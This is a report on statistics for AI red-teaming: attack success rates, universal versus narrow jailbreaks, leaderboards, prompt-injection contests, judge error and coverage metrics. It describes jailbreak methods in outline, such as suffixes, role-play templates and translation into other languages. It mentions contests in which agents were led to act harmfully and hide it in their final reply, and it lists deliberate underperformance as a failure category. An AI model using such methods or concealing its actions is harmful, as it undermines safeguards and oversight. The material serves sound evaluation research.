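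The tries also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for a tester who has stored *M* tries on a request, *k* of them successful. The chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one success is:

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) ÷ C(*M*, *N*)

C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* tries from *M*. If two of ten stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of three includes at least one success is 53%. But if the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same reply, ten tries provide no more evidence than one.

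Hughes, Price and colleagues also tested whether the same random changes worked on more than one request. They made 480 random combinations of changes to spoken requests, such as changes in speed, pitch and background noise. They tried each combination on the whole set of requests with two Google models that accept audio, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No combination worked on more than 4% of the requests for either model. They also had a language model revise prefixes, which are fixed openings placed before a request, until each prefix worked on several requests at once.

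| Attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spoken requests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N, up to 7,200 tries per request | 71% |
| Broadest of 480 random combinations | At most 4% |
| Broadest of 164 prefixes | 76.7% |

The first and last scores are close, but only the last comes from a universal attack. This is a real case of the pattern in the example of models A and B. The prefix result is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of 164 prefixes using the same requests they scored it on. That could hardly explain the gap between 4% and 76.7%.

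A best-of-N prompt that succeeds once often fails when sent again. Successful text prompts worked about 30% of the time when resent, so many of the successes were partly luck.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the tester cares about, the conditions of the attack (including the attacker's access), and the rule for combining tries. They say rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

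They illustrate the first requirement with a drug trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Comparing one reply with the best of 392 is the same kind of mistake.

The second requirement fails if the requests aren't really harmful or the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden questions about political activities. They found that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. They also show that a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable models could report an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

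They address breadth only in their appendix, where they separate success rates for universal attacks from rates for attacks made for one request. They don't argue that universal attacks deserve more weight, but their first requirement applies directly. A rate for individual suffixes on one model and a rate for a shared suffix on another estimate different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which model is safer. On the same model, the gap shows how much the success rate drops when an attacker reuses one suffix.

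### What a clean result can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no failures should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at rate *p* or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2))<sup>*n*</sup>

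With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the odds fall by a factor of about 14 if *p* = 1%, but by only 23% if *p* = 0.1%. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts if *p* = 1%, 4,602 if *p* = 0.1% and 46,049 if *p* = 0.01%. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

Kaur also argues that a success rate alone is the wrong measure of a red-teaming method. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts and learns from each has not run a hundred independent tests.

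Kaur doesn't analyse breadth, and the nearest thing is a correction for related prompts. If prompts come in families of *m*, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of prompts is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. A universal attack is an extreme case of correlation, like the earlier example in which every outcome depended on one weakness. Suppose one attack in 100 works on every request and the other 99 work on none. A tester who tries one randomly chosen attack on 520 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. A tester who tries 520 different attacks on one request each has only about a 0.5% chance of missing every universal attack, but would still have to rerun the successful attacks on other requests to learn that they were universal.

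Developers often leave out the numbers needed for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine of their published safety documents and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. The unit being counted can also cause confusion. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts drew a bad response, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were bad.

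### What recent benchmarks publish

To calculate maximum breadth, a reader needs the result for every pair of attack and request, or at least a separate success rate for each fixed attack. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on a simpler measure, the share of outcomes that passed or failed.

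The study of 17 jailbreak methods later published as *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 160 questions and nine models, and reports results by attack and model but not by question. On DeepSeek-V3, the attacks AIM and LAA both score 100%. AIM is a fixed role-play template, so its score measures the share of questions that one template works on, and 100% makes it a universal attack on that model. LAA searches for a prompt separately for each question, so its score doesn't show whether any one prompt would work on a second question.

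The same results also show that a universal attack can stop working. AIM scored 99% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 3, although Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when Chu and colleagues asked them directly. They suspect that Llama 3 had learned to reject well-known templates.

Two tests from 2026 also differ in how they treat breadth. Franco's success rates, reported by attack and model, put bounds on breadth only for the six fixed disguises, while on FAR.AI's leaderboard breadth is the standard for success.

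Readers can rarely recover the missing information. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition of the success rate ambiguous and the code for calculating it missing. They ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### The case for per-request scores

A developer who wants the model to refuse every harmful request has good reason to use a per-request score, because a request is unsafe if any attack works on it, even one that works on nothing else. Maximum breadth alone could be falsely reassuring. With random changes to spoken requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, no combination worked on more than 4% of requests, but repeated tries worked on 71%. Such searches can also be cheap. Hughes, Price and colleagues spent about $9 on 100 tries for each of the 159 requests and succeeded on half of them for GPT-4o.

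A per-request score of zero also rules out a universal attack among the fixed attacks that the tester tried on every request. A score above zero can mislead a developer who is choosing between models or deciding what to fix first. Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of requests for one model, but no single attack works on more than 2% of requests. For a second model, attacks succeed on 20% of requests, all through the same attack. The second model has the better per-request score, but an attacker who learns that one attack can use it on a fifth of all requests without further search.

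A developer can get both scores with a modest number of additional prompts. Rerunning each of 100 successful suffixes or templates on 100 other requests takes 10,000 prompts, as many as best-of-N may use on a single request. Prompts that weave the request into a story would take more work, because someone would first have to separate the story from the request.

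## What a search for failures samples

A complete table of attacks and requests shows how broadly each attack in it works, but it leaves out attacks that nobody tried. Red teams try a tiny fraction of the possible attacks and don't choose them at random, so the failures they report depend on how they searched. This matters for the premise that searches find narrow failures more easily than universal ones.

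### Four choices behind every search

Which failures a search returns depends largely on the ideas it starts from, what it rewards, when it stops and the resources available.

Against a hypothetical model, one candidate attack in 100 works on a given request and on almost nothing else, while one in 10,000 works on every request. A tester tries attacks on each of 100 requests, moving to the next request after the first success. This takes about 100 tries per request, or 10,000 in all, and produces 100 successes. On average, one of those successes is universal, but the tester can't know this without trying the successful attacks on other requests. Rerunning each one on ten other requests would reveal the universal attack and take only 1,000 more prompts.

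Some developers' bounty programmes pay only for universal attacks. A tester in such a programme discards every narrow attack and, after trying 1,000 candidates, has only about a 10% chance of finding a universal one. The tester will therefore probably report no findings, even if the model complies with any request after about 100 tries.

Universal attacks have an advantage in any search because an attack's chance of success on a randomly chosen request equals its breadth. A universal attack is therefore ten times as likely to succeed as one with a breadth of 10%. Narrow attacks can outweigh this advantage if there are enough of them, as in the example. But the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues fitted to single requests on Qwen2.5 had an average breadth of 35%, so a search on that model would often find a broad attack first. Whether searches favour narrow failures depends on how rare universal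 attacks are on the model and whether the tester selects for them.

The failures a search finds depend partly on which model it attacks first, because attacks that beat a weak model may be too simple to beat a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their prompt injection contest on other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Old ideas can also stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. In response, OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks through self-play, in which an AI system improves by competing against itself or a partner.

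Budgets can be as small as one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models on the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds in one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%. A model would get that score if every attack worked 1.4% of the time, or if about one attack in 70 always worked and the rest never did.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 and built it around a search that selects for breadth. Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks include 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of transforming the content and 6 stock follow-up messages. The researchers rewrote known prompts instead of copying them because developers tend to block exact prompts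 that have circulated widely. The blocks can form more than 10<sup>8</sup> valid combinations, or *variants*.

The researchers took two pools of variants from this space. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500, also spread evenly, using the blocks that tend to work in practice and leaving out those that seemed unpromising.

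Trying all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model. Timm and colleagues instead ran a three-stage filter separately for each model and each of the five domains.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes only 60,000 prompts per model and removes nearly all narrow attacks. A variant that works on 75% of a domain's requests has a 97% chance of passing this stage, compared with about 0.5% for one that works on 10%. The last stage reuses the 32 requests from the first two, so the final score is partly in-sample. This should make little difference for strong attacks because the early thresholds are lenient.

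A variant counts as universal if it passes the last stage in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert pool was half the size. The success rate rose about twelvefold on Grok 4.5 and about twenty-sixfold on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

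Universal failures were easy to find on these two models. About one random combination in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and finding one by random search cost about $58 on average, compared with $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who worked through requests one at a time with the same building blocks would probably have found several universal attacks and recognised them after a few reruns. The premise that searches tend to find narrow failures is therefore weak for poorly defended models. It could still hold for the other two models, where universal attacks are rarer or don't exist.

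Many of the 385 variants that succeeded on Grok 4.5 share building blocks, so they do not represent 385 separate weaknesses. When Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak, they correct for this by measuring how much the variants overlap. For equally successful variants, their correction is the one Kaur applies to related prompts, with the average overlap in place of the correlation. If that overlap were 0.2, a made-up figure, the 385 variants would count as only about five. But the expert gave each core strategy about 22 variants, so the 385 successes must span at least about 18 of the 23 strategies. Grok 4.5 evidently failed under many framings of a request, although all of them may exploit the same weakness inside the model.

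Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly found the same weak points as random search but exploited them more successfully. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two pools' average success rates across ten pairs of model and domain. This shows that both pools tended to do best on the same pairs, but it can't show that they exploited the same flaws. Both pools also used the same 67 blocks, so neither could reveal a weakness that only another technique would expose.

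### What zero findings can show

If a share *p* of all variants were universal, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so finding none rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. But 0.3% of 10<sup>8</sup> variants would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound is much looser for any single core strategy, because each received only about 43 of the random draws. Finding no universal variant in 43 draws is compatible with nearly 7% of that strategy's variants being universal.

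The expert's 500 failures are further evidence, though they don't give a simple bound because the expert didn't choose at random. If the true rate among random variants of Claude Fable 5 attacks were 0.3%, and the expert's choices raised it twelvefold, as they did on Grok 4.5, the expert should have found about 18 universal jailbreaks instead of none. The true rate is probably well below 0.3% if the blocks that work on weaker models also help against stronger ones.

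A low rate protects against attackers who can only search at random. If there were 1,000 universal variants in the space, a random search would need 100,000 tries on average to find one. FAR.AI estimates, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than about $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model. But this figure applies only to that method, and a better search could find the same jailbreak for much less.

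The zeros also provide no evidence about adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out. They explain that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. Davies reports that his team had a 100% success rate against the frontier models it tested, although these were earlier models and safety improvements had made the attacks much harder. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard as "not certified secure" and adds that the organisation held back some attacks.

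### Judge errors near the threshold

Even when a search does try a universal attack, the judge may prevent it from counting as one. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the automated judge. The judge had missed 23.6% of the replies that people considered successful and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the others. If *m* is the share of successes that the judge misses and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, an attack with true breadth *b* has an expected score of:

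*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

With these error rates, an attack that really works on 90% of requests scores about 69% on average, so it would pass the 75% test only about one time in seven. An attack would have to really work on 98% of requests to average 75%.

The error rates vary by domain, and so does the breadth an attack needs.

| Domain | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Expected score at 100% breadth | True breadth needed to average 75% |
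|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 89% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 81% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 77% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | 73% | Impossible |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | 67% | Impossible |

At face value, an attack that worked on every biological request would pass only about 8% of the time. This makes it hard to interpret the leaderboard's biology results, in which random search found no universal jailbreaks on any of the four models and the expert found none for Grok 4.5. Stronger safeguards are one plausible reason. When Timm and colleagues sent the biological requests without any jailbreak, the systems blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model wrote anything, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 blocked almost none of the requests about explosives. But the judge also missed the most successes in biology, so some universal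 jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

These corrections are rough. The biological figure comes from 60 successful replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 46%. The sample was also far from random, because for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the researchers picked about as many replies that the judge had accepted as replies that it had rejected. People counted 28% of the rejected replies as successes. If that share held for an attack with a score of 69%, its true breadth would be about 76%, not 90%. The two estimates differ because a judge's miss rate depends on the mix of replies it grades, and a strong attack produces a different mix from the one in the sample.

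Based on both estimates, the leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks on the models that had some. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown because human reviewers ultimately found no successes among the 200 sampled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The first round of labelling had counted five GPT-5.5 replies as successes, all of which the judge had rejected, but a second review overturned all five. That review covered only replies on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so it could lower the measured error rate but not raise it.

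### The Gray Swan contests

Participants in public contests bring their own ideas, so these contests can sample attacks outside a list of 67 blocks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records or selling insulin above the legal price. They succeeded more than 62,000 times across 22 models and 44 scenarios.

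The contest's $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, but also speed and being the first to break a target, which encourages contestants to use whatever works soonest. Most of the attacks it produced were narrow, but a template with a slot for the harmful task worked across many scenarios on five models.

| Model | Share of scenarios on which the template worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
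| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% |

None of these figures would meet FAR.AI's 75% standard. But that standard applies within a single domain, and the contest's scenarios had far less in common. The attacks as a whole also transferred fairly well between models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, gives a transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

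The organisers turned the results into a benchmark by keeping up to five strong attacks for each pair of model and scenario, about 4,700 in total. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. This score counts only the best attack on each request, so it can't show whether the failures came from a few templates or hundreds of separate attacks. Keeping at most five attacks per pair also removes most of the information about how often participants reused each template.

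Dziemian and colleagues ran the successor contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. This time, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The organisers hid the models' names and showed the models in a different order to each participant, which spread effort more evenly. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

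On every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But a steady rise could come from finding new weaknesses or from exploiting an old one repeatedly. On Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. To estimate how many types of failure remain unseen, a tester would first have to group the successes by type.

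The distinction also matters to developers who train on the attacks that red teams collect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more prompt injections, and warns that a larger collection may contain many repeats of the same attack.

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and each of the four broadest groups came entirely from one participant. If those four people had not entered, the contest might have missed these attacks, although someone else might have found them. A contest's results on universal attacks can therefore depend heavily on chance, even when its overall success rate comes from hundreds of thousands of attempts.

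Gray Swan has since made the contest a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The next round, in October, offered $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved, or the contest may have lost some of its best attackers.

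### Requests missing from the list

A test covers only the requests its designers thought to include. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this problem the *threat-model coverage gap*. A threat model is the set of harms, types of attack and settings that a test covers. The gap is the difference between the people its designers had in mind and the people who use the system. In the table of attacks and requests, the omitted requests are missing columns, and adding more attacks as rows cannot make up for them.

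Gaikwad compares this with failures in older fields, where the tests were sound for what they covered but did not reveal problems elsewhere. For years, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey by Ross Anderson found that almost all fraud against bank cash machines exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

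Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in a language model by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Gaikwad used an automated classifier to judge the replies.

| Language | Unsafe replies to 75 requests |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

Of the 375 replies in the other languages, 35 were unsafe (9.3%), compared with none in English. Gaikwad reports that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.13% of the time if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests translated five times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. The classifier was also small, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Gaikwad presents the experiment only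 as proof that the gap exists on this model, not as a measurement of its size.

Translation turns requests into prompts by a fixed rule, so it counts as an attack whose breadth can be measured. Its breadth here was only 7% to 11%, far from universal. But someone who already speaks Swahili doesn't have to discover the attack, and an English-only test would miss it.

Gaikwad claims more generally that automated red teaming can't close the gap, because a program that searches a fixed list of harms can't detect what the list lacks. User reports might fill in some of what is missing, but incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. The claim is convincing for programs that only reword listed requests, but less so for automation in general. Gaikwad cites an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures with multi-turn non-English conversations than with single English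 prompts. The extra turns probably account for part of the increase, but a program can find many of these failures once someone tells it to try other languages. Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker with only an English-centred list of harms found local harms as often as evaluators from the places concerned.

Gaikwad proposes scoring red teaming separately on how efficiently it searches a stated list of harms and how quickly it adds new kinds of harm to that list. Benchmarks would also have to declare which languages, legal systems and settings they cover. This would make claims about breadth more precise, since an attack that works on every request in an English benchmark may fail on requests in Bengali, and a safeguard that blocks the attack in English may not block it in Bengali.

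## Coverage metrics for safety tests

Software developers also need to know what their tests have missed. A tool records which lines of code run during the tests, and *code coverage* is the share that ran. Suppose a program has a branch that runs only when the input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never reach it, but the coverage report will list its lines as untested, and the developer can write a test for them.

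Measuring coverage by lines of code doesn't work for a language model. Its code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the same lines run whether the prompt asks for a cake recipe or a nerve agent. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) studied neural networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection. In most of them, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. What a network has learned is in its parameters, so a coverage metric has to count something other than lines of code, such as parts of the network, categories of harm or styles of attack.

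### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues counted neurons, the small units in a network that each calculate one number from the numbers they receive. For a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*:

Neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T* ÷ all neurons

A random input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues then altered inputs both to activate idle neurons and to make similar networks disagree. They found thousands of errors in 15 models. One driving model, for example, steered into a guard rail when the researchers slightly darkened a photograph. But because the search also looked for disagreement, these errors don't show that neuron coverage helped find them.

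In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They modified two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test sets for eight image models. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, though they don't call the metric useless.

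Evidence on language models is similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained random noise. The error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy ones, so most of the increase came from the inputs being unfamiliar. Coverage was better at tracking the variety of inputs, doing so in 26 of 33 configurations. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron activity differs enough between jailbreaks and normal prompts to tell them apart with 93.61% accuracy. This difference could help a developer build a detector, but it doesn't show that a test with higher coverage finds more failures.

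A universal attack would barely change neuron coverage. The first prompt with a universal suffix might activate some new neurons, but the metric counts each neuron only once, so later prompts with the same suffix would add little. The metric also doesn't measure whether the attack worked, so a suffix that got the model to comply with a thousand requests could get the same score as one that always failed.

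Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, propose that any coverage metric should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They show that a newer metric, based on how much neurons' outputs vary, meets none of these requirements. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

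### Coverage of policies and topics

Researchers who red-team language models now mostly count categories of harm. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, have a language model write attacks from a description of each forbidden category, which they call a policy. With *P* policies and *L* languages, their coverage score is:

Coverage = (1/*PL*) × number of policy–language pairs with more than *N* unique successful prompts

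They set *N* at 1,000 out of 10,000 generated prompts, so a pair counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts are unique successes. A prompt is unique if its word pairs differ enough from those of every earlier success. Their diversity score counts topics instead:

Diversity = (1/*PL*) × sum of the number of distinct topics in each pair

To count topics, a program takes up to 1,000 successful prompts, converts each into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar ones.

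The filter for unique prompts is meant to stop a tester from raising the score by changing one word at a time, but it can also hide a universal attack. Imagine a 100-word template that works on every request, with a different 12-word request inserted each time. If similarity is the share of all word pairs in two prompts that appear in both, any two of these prompts score about 0.8. Hu and colleagues' limit is 1/3, so the filter would reject every success after the first, and coverage would be zero. If the attack were instead a 20-word suffix added to different 40-word requests, similarity would be about 0.19, so the prompts would pass the filter and coverage could reach 100%. Two equally broad attacks could therefore get opposite scores because of their length.

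The filter also fails the requirement that the order of prompts shouldn't matter. If prompt B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other, the tester counts two unique successes when A and C come first but only one when B comes first.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one highly effective strategy can raise coverage while lowering diversity. They demonstrated the trade-off by training the attacking model on 2,000 successful prompts per policy. In one version, they sampled the prompts at random. In the others, they took a larger pool and removed the prompts most similar to each other. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and all prompts were in English.

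| Training prompts for the attacker | Policies covered | Average attack success rate | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Most varied 2,000 of 3,000 | 13 of 14 | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| Most varied 2,000 of 5,000 | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 |

The number of topics nearly doubled while the success rate fell by less than four percentage points. In another experiment, training the attacker on nine policies also raised its success rate on policies left out of the training, typically by two to four times, which suggests that some strategies worked on more than one policy. But neither score shows how many policies any one strategy worked on.

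### Activated categories and novelty

A looser kind of coverage requires only one success per category. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six categories, including leaking data and deliberately underperforming. If *V*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) scores how badly the model fails in category *j* on prompt *p*, and *τ*<sub>j</sub> is that category's threshold, then with *k* categories:

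Coverage = (1/*k*) × number of categories in which the highest *V*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) exceeds *τ*<sub>j</sub>

The score is 100% whether one attack works in all six categories or six attacks each work in a different one. It is calculated in the same way as the best-attack-per-request score, but over categories instead of requests.

Wei and colleagues also have experts rate each failure from 1 to 10 on four qualities and combine the ratings:

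Score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Their "breadth" score measures how easily similar prompts trigger the same failure, not the share of requests on which an attack works. Even if experts scored breadth as that share, a difference in novelty could outweigh it. For example, two attacks might both score 9 for severity and 10 for reproducibility. A well-known universal template with 10 for breadth and 1 for novelty would then get 7.8 overall, below the 8.2 for a new trick with 3 for breadth and 10 for novelty.

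Some evidence also supports requiring variety. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the full search found 47 failures across all six categories. Without the requirement that prompts differ, it found 39 failures in four categories, because the search kept producing similar prompts. Without the requirement to cover categories, it found 44 failures, but in only two of them.

### One attack in each cell

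*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search for attacks. It stores prompts in a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, a program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A judge then compares the target model's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

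The method depends on attacks being somewhat general. Samvelyan and colleagues expected a prompt that works for one kind of crime to need only small changes to work for another, and the search did worse when it couldn't reuse earlier prompts. But a prompt that works everywhere can fill the archive with near-copies, so they added a filter that rejects a rewritten prompt worded too much like the original.

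| Search | Attack success rate | Overlap in wording (0 = none, 1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in several cells. Samvelyan and colleagues note that this reuse can reveal a failure that doesn't depend on the category, but they chose the filter to preserve variety. A tester looking for universal attacks would want to examine the prompts that the filter removed.

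The 99% doesn't prove that those prompts were universal. GPT-4, which judged this comparison, checked only whether a reply was unsafe, not whether it matched the cell's category. A prompt that always drew the same harmful answer could have succeeded in several cells without getting the model to comply with any other harmful request. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a later version that keeps every qualifying prompt in a cell. This preserves more of the repeated successes, but a tester would still have to try each attack in the other cells to measure how broadly it works.

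Varied attacks are useful for repairing a model. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives, and the attack success rate on prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the repaired model, the success rate reached 39%. The training therefore protected the model much better against prompts like the old ones than against a new search.

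A diversity score is reasonable for a developer who wants training data, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a thousand unrelated narrow failures can score far higher than one template that gets a model to comply with a thousand requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Good-Turing estimates of unseen failures

Grids and lists of policies can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' statistics to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

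The simplest of these tools is the Good-Turing estimate. If *n*<sub>1</sub> types have appeared exactly once in *n* attempts, then:

Estimated chance that the next attempt shows a new type = *n*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *n*

If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 12 types of failure appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Attempts that produce no failure count as a single, very common type. If one of the 1,000 attempts is picked at random, there is a 1.2% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 999, because this is true only of the 12 attempts whose type appeared once. The chance that the next attempt's type doesn't appear among the first 1,000 is nearly the same.

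The formal definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) assumes independent attempts from one unchanging distribution. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions. If the red team resends each of the 12 rare successes and each works again, no type has appeared only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the team has learned nothing about failures it hasn't seen. Conversely, an attacker who thinks of a new method may find several new types in a row after a long time without any.

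Adaptation doesn't always make the estimate unreliable. Böhme tested the estimate on AFL, a program that builds new test inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the software. Over 8.2 months of total testing on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. But AFL follows the same rules throughout, whereas a human red-teamer can read about a new kind of attack and switch to it the next day.

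The estimate also depends on how the tester groups attacks into types. If a tester finds 1,000 different suffixes that all exploit the same weakness, the estimate is 100% when they are grouped by wording (1,000 types) and zero when they are grouped by mechanism (one type).

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a test finds no failures, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error. This works because the tester also counts harmless behaviours, such as the different paths that inputs take through a program, and an error would show up as a new behaviour. If a red team records only "refused" or "complied" and every reply is a refusal, the estimate is zero after ten attempts or ten million. The team would need to classify the model's behaviour more finely, and neuron coverage was an attempt to do this.

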